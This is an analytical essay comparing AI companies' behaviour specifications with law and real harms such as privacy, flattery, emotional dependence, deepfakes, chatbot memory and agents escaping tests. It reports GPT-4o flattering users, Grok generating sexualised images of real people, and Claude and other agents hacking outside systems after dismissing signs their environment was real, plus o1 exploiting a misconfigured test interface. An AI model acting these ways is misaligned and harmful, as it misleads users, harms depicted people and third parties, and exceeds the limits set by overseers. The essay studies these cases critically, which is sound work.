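A model trained on Anthropic's considerations would start by considering Sam's purpose, which might be to plan the team's workload, find something kind to say, or get Dana moved off a project. The autonomy consideration protects decisions within Sam's own life, which don't include Dana's health. Her privacy counts as a third party's interest. Claude would probably decline to guess at a diagnosis and offer to help Sam ask Dana how she is. It could also help the frightened friend, and might notice what the manager was really asking for.

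But Claude cannot check who Sam is. If he learns that worried friends get answers, he can claim to be one. Anthropic acknowledges that relying on judgement sacrifices some predictability, transparency and ease of evaluation. It says clear rules make the most sense when errors are severe, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would reward manipulation. Requests about Dana seem to meet at least the last condition, so Anthropic's reasoning appears to support a fairly firm rule here.

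The table shows how the approaches would probably handle four versions of the request. The last column covers a third approach, discussed later, in which the model simply follows the law.

| Request | Rule against revealing sensitive facts | Trained judgement | Existing law only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A curious colleague asks what illness Dana has | Refuses | Probably refuses and suggests asking her | Little reason to refuse |
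| A frightened friend asks about suicide risk | Refuses, wrongly | Probably helps | Little reason to refuse |
| The curious colleague pretends to be the friend | Refuses | May help, wrongly | Little reason to refuse |
| A manager asks who will miss work | May answer, wrongly | Depends on noticing that health is involved | Discrimination and data protection law may apply |

Anthropic also argues for judgement on the grounds that a model trained to follow a rule may draw a broader conclusion about itself. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, Claude might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule against ever discussing other people's health could have the same effect. Experiments are needed to establish whether training generalises in this way.

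Both companies combine rules with judgement. Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions, and OpenAI now wants models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions do not address. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the gap between the two documents has widened, because OpenAI still writes rules of action and has removed sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI classed those sections as style. Mowshowitz argues that loving humanity is not a matter of style, which is a fair point here because a model facing a harm that no rule covers would have only such general attitudes to draw on.

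### Using the law itself as the specification

Some researchers would rather take a model's norms from law than from a company. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey this approach, which they call legal alignment, in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. Their main reason is legitimacy. Democracies make law through public procedures that citizens can contest, whereas companies choose the principles in a specification with little outside scrutiny. Law also reflects long experience of balancing interests and adapting old rules to new conditions.

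Researchers describe three ways developers can use law to guide AI models. Developers can make a model obey the legal rules that would bind a human in its position. For example, a model marketing a product would refuse to make fraudulent claims, whether or not fraud law applies to AI systems. Developers can also borrow the methods judges use to interpret unclear texts, or use legal concepts as a blueprint for addressing problems of trust and cooperation.

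In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) tested the first of these with French criminal law, using 1,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. One model sorted each prompt into one or more of five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud, and abuse of vulnerable people. The model under test then answered the prompt, received the relevant articles of the penal code, criticised its answer against them, and rewrote it. For comparison, the researchers also ran the part of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier method, in which a model criticises and revises its answers using short principles. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-5, acting as judge, still found harmful.

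| Model | Original answer | After Constitutional AI | After Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

Statutory AI also took less than half the computing time of Constitutional AI. But the result is weaker evidence for law than it looks. The models using Statutory AI received articles chosen to match the prompt, while those using Constitutional AI worked through randomly picked principles, so relevance may explain part of the difference. The rewriting instruction also covered harmful and unethical content, not only illegal content. The researchers left out the later stages of Constitutional AI, which train the model on its revised answers.

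The more important limitation for unrecognised interests is that the method had no provisions to apply when no article fit a prompt. The classifier gave such prompts no theme, and Delage and colleagues drew their 1,000 test prompts only from those with a theme. The five themes covered about 80% of the dataset. The rest included requests about assisted murder, false historical events and sexual content.

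Dana's case would fail less obviously. The classifier would probably put Sam's request under confidential information, for which the researchers chose an article on people who disclose secrets entrusted to them through their position or profession. Nobody entrusted Sam with a secret, so a model that applied the article carefully would find no offence. It might refuse anyway, because it is instructed to check whether an answer could lead to a violation "even minimally".

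A model that takes its norms only from current law will lack any norm the law has not yet adopted. In late 1902, after Roberson lost her case, such a model would have had no reason under New York law to refuse to design the flour poster. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound that other approaches should supplement, and they accept that law will sometimes be an incomplete guide.

They suggest having models reason as judges do in those situations, for example by comparing a new case with decided ones or by asking what purpose a rule serves. Warren and Brandeis derived a right of privacy in much that way. But the same kind of reasoning led judges in New York and Georgia to opposite results, so a developer could not use it to decide which answer to train. Developers would also have to choose a country. If Dana lives in Lyon, Sam in Texas and the servers are in Ireland, several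 legal systems have some claim to govern the answer, and they protect Dana differently.

### Comparing company policies with government rules

If companies do state norms before governments, a systematic comparison of company and government policies should reveal some of those norms. The best-known attempt is AIR 2024, a taxonomy by Yi Zeng, Kevin Klyman and colleagues. They read 16 companies' policies and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and sorted the risks they found into 314 categories. The privacy categories combine ways of misusing data with kinds of data, so they include the unauthorised inference of health information, which is what Sam requested.

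A category that appears in company policies but in no government text may be a norm ahead of the law, or general law may already cover the conduct. Fraud, for example, is illegal even in a country whose AI policies never mention it. The company texts in AIR 2024 were also largely rules about what customers may do with a product. A ban on customers using a model to profile people doesn't specify what the model should say to Sam.

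In 2025 Lily Stelling, Mick Yang and colleagues made a narrower comparison, checking documents from more than a dozen companies for commitments similar to the safety measures in the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Where they found one, the company had adopted the practice before the code was final. The measures mostly concern how companies assess and manage severe risks, so the comparison has little bearing on Dana's case.

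Both studies also compare only existing texts, so a harm that neither companies nor governments had thought of is missing from both sets and is not counted as a miss.

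## Specification, harm and law in date order: five cases

A harm that companies and governments both overlooked comes to light only after it has happened, so this section starts from five harms that are now well known and looks at what developers had written beforehand. The five are flattery by chatbots, emotional dependence on chatbots, sexual or false images of real people, misuse of remembered personal facts, and AI agents breaking into outside systems during tests.

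Each case needs dates for the first specific clause, the first widely reported harm, and the first binding law or enforcement. A clause written between the harm and the law is early, as before. A clause within about three months of the law counts here as simultaneous, and anything after that is late. Most of the clauses below are OpenAI's, because it archives old versions of the Model Spec and keeps a changelog. These records also make OpenAI's failures easier to find than its competitors'.

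### Flattery

Chatbots often tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI added a section against it to the Model Spec on 12 February 2025. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) still tells the model to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". The facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question.

In one of the examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. The poem doesn't follow the usual five-seven-five syllable pattern, and a reply that only praises it is a violation. The approved reply mentions the syllables only after three sentences of praise and a tip about imagery.

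On 25 April 2025, ten weeks after adding the section, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described the new version as more proactive and "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Within days, users posted examples of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas and applauding someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update on 29 April.

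OpenAI had unknowingly trained the model against a norm it had already stated. It explained the failure that May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. None of the tests that decided the launch measured flattery.

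That June, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. For the April problem, it had depended on users' reports.

The February clause came before the press coverage and official warnings about sycophancy but after researchers and users had noticed it, so whether it anticipated the harm depends on whose knowledge counts. Anthropic's researchers described sycophancy in 2022, and a year later they found it in all five assistants they tested. Users had noticed it too. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced the February version, lists critical feedback among the things people had asked for. The press discovered sycophancy in April 2025. That December, dozens of American attorneys general sent AI companies a non-binding letter that warned about "sycophantic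 and delusional outputs" and suggested that some of these might break existing state laws.

OpenAI's published scores can't show whether later models obey the clause. Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe the test behind those scores in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. It has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses, or between two and three per clause. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. A model that failed all three prompts on one clause would lose only about half a percentage point overall. Guo and Wolfe call the result a "low-resolution view" and note that the prompts are simple and everyday. They also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the test gives trivial and vital clauses the same weight.

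### Emotional dependence

The oldest clause in the five cases concerns dependence and came from DeepMind. In September 2022, its researchers trained an experimental chatbot called Sparrow on 23 rules, one of which prohibited it from building a relationship with the user. People who deliberately tried to make Sparrow break its rules succeeded about 8% of the time. Anthropic borrowed from the list for its 2023 constitution and had its AI judge prefer the response least intended to build a relationship.

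Public reports of harm followed within months. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In March, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot about climate change. The subject became prominent in the United States in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

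DeepMind's rule thus arguably counts as a successful prediction, since it was specific enough to violate and came before the scandals. But it required little foresight. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum was startled by how readily people confided in his simple chatbot ELIZA, and in 2021 DeepMind's own researchers warned about people trusting humanlike systems too much. The rule was also too broad to last, since companies now want their models to be warm, and a lonely person may benefit from an assistant that remembers how last week's job interview went.

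OpenAI published a specific clause only on 27 October 2025. It forbids any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions", and no user or business can turn it off. The examples are fairly exact. If a user confesses romantic feelings, the model may answer kindly and say that such feelings are fine as long as they don't crowd out the rest of life, but it may not reply "Don't worry about the others, as I see you like they never could."

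In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. The parents later amended their complaint to blame the Model Spec. They allege that OpenAI's guidance in 2022 was to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 it replaced this with an instruction to keep talking. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec still says that in conversations about mental health the model should "never change or quit the conversation".

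That instruction is reasonable because a person in distress may feel abandoned if the chatbot suddenly refuses to talk. The same version also forbids the model to encourage or enable self-harm. If the parents are right, however, a clause written to prevent abrupt refusals helped to cause a worse mistake.

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, nine days after OpenAI's clause, although the governor had signed it in May. It requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's law followed on 1 January 2026, with extra protection for children and a right for injured users to sue. Neither law deals with an adult who gradually stops seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company, but OpenAI's clause does, so it is ahead of both states on that narrower problem.

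OpenAI was slower on children. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 on 18 December 2025, but did not clarify how models should handle relationships with teenagers until August 2026.

On the day it published the clause, OpenAI reported that the latest GPT-5 complied in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. If those figures are roughly right, the training worked quickly once the company had decided what it wanted. But the figures come from OpenAI's own automated grader, and a test conversation is much shorter than months of nightly chats.

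In a related clause, OpenAI in September 2025 forbade the model to pursue revenue for the company as a goal. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the same section also covers the company's intention not to optimise responses for "non-beneficial time-on-site". That intention addresses the cause of dependence more directly than any rule about flirting, because a company that earns more from longer conversations has a reason to let attachment grow. But the model cannot ensure that OpenAI follows through, because the company's staff decide what to reward in training.

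### Images of real people

No developer anticipated sexual deepfakes. In December 2017, the news site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos. In 2019, five years before the first Model Spec, Virginia extended its law on non-consensual sexual images to cover such fakes, and other states followed.

OpenAI mentions the subject only in passing. It notes that many people had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first Model Spec, and says it is exploring one while "drawing a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. This sentence is in a commentary box, which is meant for human readers and does not instruct the model. The instructions nearby forbid depictions of non-consensual sexual activity, and erotica in most contexts, but they don't single out pictures of a real person. The rule closest to a right of publicity in that version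 requires a model that speaks to use the preset voice that the user or developer has chosen.

OpenAI wrote its main rules on likeness for particular products. When it launched the video app Sora on 30 September 2025, it let users put living people in videos only if those people had opted in. That was stricter than most American law. But the rule did not cover dead people, and users soon made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and other famous people. OpenAI paused depictions of King on 16 October at his estate's request, and said representatives of other recently deceased figures could ask for the same treatment.

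OpenAI can't easily excuse this as ignorance of a new harm. In 1982, in a suit that King's estate and others brought against a company selling plastic busts of him, Georgia's highest court ruled that the right of publicity survives death. A lawyer looking for precedents on dead celebrities would have found that case. American free speech law might still protect many of the videos, since a satirical clip differs from a souvenir, but OpenAI could have foreseen that somebody would object.

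Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers requests in public on the social network X. In the last days of 2025, users began asking it to undress women in photographs the women had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI first restricted the image feature to paying customers. In mid-January 2026, it said it had blocked Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes.

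xAI already had a suitable rule in its acceptable use policy, which forbade pornographic depictions of real people. But the policy was addressed to customers, and the company had evidently not trained Grok to refuse requests for such depictions. The policy lets the company ban users after the event, which does little for a woman who finds the picture under her own post.

American law had a similar gap. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including computer-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Platforms had a year to set up the removal process, so that duty did not yet apply when the Grok images spread. The Act covers people who publish such images and sites that host them, but little in it applies to a company whose model produces them. The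 European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in January 2026. Britain went further than the American law in February, making it a crime to create such an image of an adult or to ask for one.

A specification could have placed a duty on the maker of the image, which the American statute did not. xAI had ample opportunity to write one, since the harm had been well known for eight years.

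### Remembered and inferred facts

OpenAI's October 2026 guidance on memory gives the example of a woman whose pregnancy must not appear in an email to colleagues. In 2012, the *New York Times* had described how the retailer Target predicted from women's shopping which of them were pregnant. A father was said to have learned about his teenage daughter's pregnancy from the coupons that Target sent her. The anecdote may be too neat to be true, but it made the danger of inferring private facts widely known fourteen years before OpenAI's guidance.

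European law had also covered the matter for years. The GDPR applies to whatever a company stores about its users, and in 2022 the EU's highest court held that facts from which someone could infer a person's sexual orientation deserve the same protection as an explicit statement of it. In 2023, Italy's regulator used the GDPR to block ChatGPT for about a month. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal activity protects a user who writes to colleagues, but not OpenAI, which stores the memories.

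Several of the new provisions resemble the American principles of 1973. KIberblick reports that the model must answer questions about how it used personal context fully and accurately, much as the HEW committee wanted people to be able to learn how an organisation used their records. The rule that a single request does not establish a lasting preference loosely resembles the principle against reusing information for new purposes. Preferences the model infers may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. If a supplier's bank details have changed, an agent that pays bills automatically must stop and ask.

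OpenAI had published part of this earlier, in October 2025, when it told the model to "be mindful of information flow", to treat unlabelled material as confidential by default, and to consider whether a recipient was trustworthy before sending anything private. OpenAI seems to have written those instructions with hackers and carelessly built software connections in mind. They would not clearly have covered the pregnancy example, in which the model shows a draft only to the woman herself and she sends it without noticing.

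It is difficult to name a first scandal over chatbot memory. Complaints were mostly mild. In May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison complained about a picture he had requested of his dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT had added a sign with the name of his home town because it remembered where he lived. He disliked having old conversations influence new ones without his say. OpenAI also said in its account of the GPT-4o failure that stored memories sometimes made flattery worse.

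The clause came later than data protection law, though it may be anticipatory if the harm is an assistant leaking a remembered secret into its user's own draft. Late is the fairer description, because the clause adds little to a principle that regulators were already enforcing. Nobody outside OpenAI yet knows how well its models follow the clause. KIberblick suggests that users check by asking the model why it personalised an answer. But a model can give a plausible explanation that is false, so the check shows more about how the model answers such questions than about how it uses its memory.

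### Agents that left their tests

By late 2025 chatbots were also acting as agents that could browse, run programs and send messages by themselves. OpenAI added rules for agents on 12 September 2025, shortly after releasing ChatGPT agent. The model must stay within an agreed scope and minimize side effects. It should back up files before changing them irreversibly, and prefer archiving old emails to deleting them. Hacking is "always prohibited unless explicitly authorized".

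In the October 2025 text, OpenAI also presciently told the model to "act as if side effects will manifest in reality" unless it had explicit instructions otherwise, even if it was probably in a simulation or a test. OpenAI's stated reason was that tests are useless if the model behaves differently in them.

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks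 recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also escaped test environments and hacked other systems, and Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by theirs.

OpenAI's clause counts as anticipated because it is dated and specific, and describes almost exactly the mistake that the models made. OpenAI's staff had some warning. In September 2024 the company had reported that its o1 model, faced with a security puzzle whose target had failed to start, found a misconfigured interface and used it to reach the machine hosting the test. That incident harmed nobody outside, but it may well be why OpenAI wrote the clause.

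Describing the case more broadly would again change the conclusion. In 1988, a student named Robert Morris released a program onto the early internet, apparently as an experiment, and it disabled thousands of computers. A jury convicted him under the US hacking law of 1986. If the case is described as an experiment that escaped onto other people's machines, the problem is as old as that law. The new part was that a model attacked a real company because it misidentified the company as imaginary.

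Claude's behaviour does not test OpenAI's clause, because Anthropic did not train Claude on it. In its constitution, Anthropic asked Claude to behave consistently whether or not it was being tested, but that does not quite address a model that has permission to attack a pretend network. The failure of OpenAI's own agents is stronger evidence, although the clause's wording may also have excused what they did. A tester who asks for hacking has authorised it, and one who calls the target a simulation has arguably given the instruction that makes the rule stop applying.

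The October 2026 version closes that gap. Mowshowitz quotes the new sentence, which applies even when a task "is described as, or shows signs of being" part of a simulation. The older text covered a model that guessed it was in a test, and the new text also covers one that has been told it is. The models in Anthropic's four incidents had been told this, so the change looks like a repair made after the event. Mowshowitz finds it odd that OpenAI mentions only side effects, since the main effects of an action are just as real. His objection matters here because, when a model's task is to break into a network, the break-in is the intended effect.

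Governments have not settled on a response. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Since August, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026), some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to such tests because it exempts research. Ordinary hacking laws are also hard to apply, because they generally require a person who meant to gain access without permission.

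### The dates compared

| Case | First specific clause | First widely reported harm | First binding law or enforcement | Did the models comply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | February 2025, OpenAI | April 2025; known to researchers from 2022 | None identified; official warning in December 2025 | No, in April 2025 | Early |
| Emotional dependence | September 2022, DeepMind; October 2025, OpenAI | February 2023 | February 2023, Italy, under data law; November 2025, New York, specific law | Sparrow mostly; GPT-5 mostly, by OpenAI's own test | DeepMind anticipated; OpenAI simultaneous |
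| Sexual images of real people | February 2025, OpenAI, in commentary only | December 2017 | 2019, Virginia; May 2025, US federal law | Grok did not follow xAI's policy | Late |
| Remembered and inferred facts | October 2026, OpenAI; a general version in 2025 | 2012 for inference; no clear date for chatbots | May 2018, GDPR | Unknown | Late |
| Agents leaving tests | By October 2025, OpenAI | By July 2026 | Investigations planned for December 2026 | No | Anticipated |

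DeepMind and OpenAI wrote the two clauses that came before the harm while building the kind of system that would later cause it, and each had already seen a small version of the problem. The late clauses concern older kinds of injury that AI made easier to inflict. Developers had no advantage over the general public in recognizing these injuries, and they could copy from legislators.

The compliance column is less encouraging, but the selection problem biases it, because a model that obeyed a clause may have prevented the scandal that would have put that clause in the table. The table therefore can't be used to estimate how often models obey their specifications. It does show that publishing a norm doesn't guarantee compliance, even when the company wrote the norm only weeks before.

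Luck is also hard to rule out with so few cases. Guo and Wolfe divided OpenAI's Model Spec into 225 clauses. If each clause had a 0.1% chance of seeming to fit any given harm, at least one would seem to fit about 20% of the time, and OpenAI could expect about one match in five cases by luck alone, which is the number it got. The true chance is probably much lower, since most clauses concern things like formatting or following instructions, and a sentence about side effects in simulations would hardly fit another harm. Still, one clear match is too few to show that OpenAI can reliably anticipate harms.

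Several of the verdicts would change under another reading. If the general clause on information flow covers memory, that date could move back a year. If sycophancy is dated from the first newspaper stories, the flattery clause could count as anticipated. OpenAI's remark about deepfakes would still be late even if it were read as an instruction. The verdict on the agent clause is the least likely to change, because the clause's date and meaning are both fairly plain.

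### Defaults that developers relaxed

False alarms are less well documented than scandals, but some appear in old versions of the rules. OpenAI's first Model Spec, of May 2024, had a section called "Don't try to change anyone's mind". When a user insisted that the earth was flat, the approved reply was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the assistant was not there to persuade them. In the October 2025 version, a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind. That version lists the reply "You're entitled to your opinion, I'm not here to convince you!" as a violation. The situations differ because the second user asked for an argument, but OpenAI had plainly decided that its first rule made the model evasive.

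OpenAI also relaxed its rules on faces. In April 2022, it barred users of its image generator DALL-E 2 from uploading realistic faces. It lifted that ban in September, saying that its safeguards had improved. In March 2025, it began letting ChatGPT draw adult public figures unless they opted out. Satirists and teachers had a good case for relaxing the rules, and the original caution may have been a false alarm for their uses. After the Sora and Grok episodes, however, that caution looks more justified for other uses than it did in 2022. The opt-out also makes the people depicted responsible for objecting.

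OpenAI's approach to flattery swung less widely. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it advertised the model as less sycophantic, and many users found it cold and asked for GPT-4o back. Within days, OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers and made GPT-5 friendlier. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, nearly ten months after the failed update. The complaints suggest that OpenAI had overcorrected, but they may equally show how attached some users had become to a flattering model, the harm that the clause on dependence was meant to address.

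In August 2026 OpenAI deleted guidance it had written for models that could not yet reason before answering. Nobody had objected to the guidance, but it had become useless as the models improved. Sweden's rules on separate computer files had also become useless.

The most recent relaxation is the hardest to judge. In October 2026, seven weeks after Anthropic disclosed the last of its four break-ins, OpenAI lowered the side-effects principle to user level but kept the new sentence about simulations at root level. If the change proves harmless, the old rule was stricter than necessary.

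## Surveys and usage data as early signs of an interest

OpenAI addressed three of the five harms only after newspapers had reported them. A developer that wants to learn of such harms sooner can ask people what they would object to, or study how they already use its product. Either method might reveal an interest before anyone has called harm to it an injury or blamed a company for it.

### From a theory of privacy to a questionnaire

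Many surveys of privacy norms use contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's idea that information should flow in ways that fit its setting. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) calls it the "de facto standard" for reasoning about what people expect of AI agents.

Each flow of information has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition under which it is shared, such as consent. To turn the theory into a survey, researchers choose several values for each parameter, combine them into short descriptions of flows, and ask people how acceptable each flow is.

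Suppose Maya asks her AI assistant to move Thursday's meeting with a client. The assistant sees a fertility clinic appointment in her calendar for that day and tells the client about it. A survey could vary this flow of information as follows.

| Parameter | What happened | Other values to test |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Maya's AI assistant | A human secretary |
| Recipient | A client | Her manager; a close friend |
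| Subject | Maya | Her husband |
| Type of information | The clinic appointment | "A medical appointment"; "not available" |
| Condition | Sent without asking her | She approved the draft; the recipient promised to keep it confidential |

These values combine into 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 108 descriptions, which people could rate from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). The researchers would compare flows that differ only in the sender to find an interest that AI has created or sharpened. The average ratings below are invented.

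| Sender of the clinic appointment | Sent without asking | Maya approved the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human secretary | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| AI assistant | −1.1 | 0.9 |

People in this example dislike the unapproved message from either sender, but they rate it 0.7 points worse when it comes from the assistant. The gap disappears once Maya has seen the draft. A developer could conclude that an assistant should show its user any message containing health information before sending it. That norm is specific enough to violate, and the developer could write it before anyone had complained.

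Researchers must still think of the right information flow to ask about. In Hart's terms, a survey does little to reduce ignorance of fact, because respondents can't rate a danger that the questionnaire omits. It helps more with unsettled aims, since it makes people weigh convenience against privacy before a judge or developer has to do it for them.

AI assistants also fit the five parameters awkwardly. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), a study of older adults and voice-controlled devices, reports that the research team debated how to categorise the device itself. Someone talking to a smart speaker may think of it as the recipient, while its maker may regard it as a channel to the company.

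### Parents and connected toys

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) generally requires online services to get parents' consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulation*, Apthorpe, Varghese and Feamster (2019) tested whether the law's requirements matched what parents wanted from internet-connected toys. They turned the government's compliance advice into conditions such as "if its owner has given verifiable consent", and combined these with five kinds of device, including a smart doll and a toy robot, to produce 1,056 information flows. Each of 195 American parents rated 33 flows, all about one device and one type of information.

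On average, parents rated a flow 0.73 points higher with a condition derived from COPPA than without one. Conditions about notice and consent scored 0.43 points higher than conditions about confidentiality and security. The condition that a toy's privacy policy permitted the collection scored 0.53 points below the other notice and consent conditions. Parents mostly rejected collection for advertising, which COPPA also prohibits for the types of information in the survey.

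Congress wrote COPPA long before connected dolls were common, so the law's conditions seem to have carried over well to a new product, as the HEW committee's principles did. But the law may also have shaped the opinions the survey measured. Parents who knew of COPPA rated all flows 0.75 points higher than other parents did, perhaps because they assumed that it protected their children. Apthorpe and colleagues worry that this confidence is misplaced, since earlier research had found violations in many children's apps and some toys.

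The survey came too late to anticipate the main harm. Hackers had already stolen the personal information of more than six million children from the toy maker VTech, and Germany had banned a talking doll over fears of spying. But the method could work earlier. Apthorpe and colleagues suggest that manufacturers survey people while a device is still in development, and that officials check whether an old law's conditions still satisfy people when applied to new technology.

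Each flow received only about six ratings. If individual answers typically differ from the average by 1.2 points, the average of six has a standard error of about 1.2 / √6, or 0.5 points. That hardly affects a comparison across hundreds of flows, but it makes any single surprising flow hard to trust, and a new interest would probably first appear as a single surprising flow. One possible example is that parents disliked toys collecting a child's birthday under 10 of the 15 conditions, though they accepted the same conditions for most other information. They may have been thinking of identity theft, or the result may be noise, because only 11 parents answered those questions.

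Averages can also obscure the views of a minority with more at stake. A parent hiding from a violent former partner has reason to fear a toy that records a child's location, but her answer would barely change the average of 195 answers. Apthorpe and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend recruiting vulnerable groups separately when a law is meant to protect them.

### Reactions to Google Glass, and scenarios by lay people

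Google demonstrated Glass, its camera glasses, in 2012 and began selling them to selected testers for $1,500 the next year. People argued about Glass online when very few of them could have met a wearer. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, examined such discussions to see how people gave privacy new meanings. They wanted a way around Collingridge's dilemma, but considered scenarios of future morality too speculative and thought that treating a technology's introduction as a social experiment meant giving up on foresight. They argue that studying people's first reactions permits a "modest and empirically informed form of anticipation".

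Events support the modest claim. Much of the public alarm over Glass was that wearers might film or identify bystanders without their noticing. A Seattle bar announced a ban in March 2013, before most testers had received their glasses. In May, members of Congress asked Google about face recognition, and within weeks Google said it would not approve apps that used it. In 2024, two Harvard students connected Meta's camera glasses, which anyone could buy, to a face search engine and identified strangers in public. Objectors had described this danger more than ten years before the students demonstrated it.

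However, comments of this kind are already complaints, so they can reveal an interest before the injury becomes common, but only after people have put that interest into words. They also show what some people worry about, but not how many share the worry. And Glass was unusually easy to object to because the camera sat on the wearer's face, whereas bystanders can't see a chatbot gradually building up a memory of its user.

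Researchers can also ask lay people to imagine harms. In 2023, Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger had 119 news consumers, content creators and technology developers write scenarios about how generative AI might damage the news. In 2024, Jimin Mun and colleagues asked 295 people to suggest uses for AI, and then to describe the harms that could come from developing each use and from not developing it. Some of the harms they raised, such as a loss of trust in institutions, complemented those on experts' lists. Asking about the harms of not developing a use is a sensible guard against false alarms, because it makes people consider what they would lose under a ban.

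Large collections of scenarios are weak evidence of foresight because a few will probably seem to fit a later scandal by luck. Scenario writers may also be repeating what they have read in the news. A developer could still use the scenarios as suggestions, provided it chose which to act on before it knew which had come true.

### What people say they want from chatbots and agents

Surveys about AI have so far found fewer new norms than one might expect. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short descriptions each, in which someone shared the respondent's ChatGPT conversations with another organisation. How appropriate people found the sharing depended on whether they had consented, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether someone had removed identifying details. The recipient, the purpose,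 the kind of conversation and the country had no detectable effect, and people objected about as much to sharing with a hospital as with a big technology company.

This result is awkward for contextual integrity, which implies that recipients and purposes should matter. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to any sharing of chatbot conversations, or that the survey may have missed the distinctions they care about. Another possible reason is that each description concerned a collection of conversations. People could reasonably want a hospital to know about an allergy but not to read everything they have typed about it. Whatever the explanation, consent and anonymity are old demands that data protection law already recognises.

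The same survey shows a gap between what people say and what they do. In it, 82% of respondents called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, but 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. On average, respondents also said they would refuse a hypothetical offer of a subscription worth $200 a month in exchange for giving a chatbot access to their email, search history or device.

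Apthorpe and colleagues argue that legislators should give more weight to people's stated objections than to their behaviour, because confusing products and poor disclosure affect what people do. Their argument is stronger here than the view, which a developer might hold, that objections are easy to state and behaviour is the better guide. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a lump at two in the morning may want nobody else to read the question, but accept that risk without approving of it because she badly needs an answer.

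Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, came closer to the comparison in Maya's case. They took 60 situations in which sharing information would break a common privacy norm, and used an AI model to write nine versions of a message for each, ranging from general to very detailed and from anonymous to fully identifiable. Each of 169 participants judged the versions for ten situations, as the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about. Three of the six experimental groups read that a human had written the message, and the other three that an AI agent had sent it on someone's behalf.

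People accepted less identifying information when an agent was doing the sharing. In one scenario, a friend's agent told a mutual friend about a participant's recent trauma. The participant accepted general versions of the message but rejected detailed ones. Neither a ban on passing on other people's traumas nor blanket permission to mention them would have matched this preference. The finding suggests that agents should leave out names and identifying details unless the message needs them, a norm that privacy law rarely imposes on private individuals.

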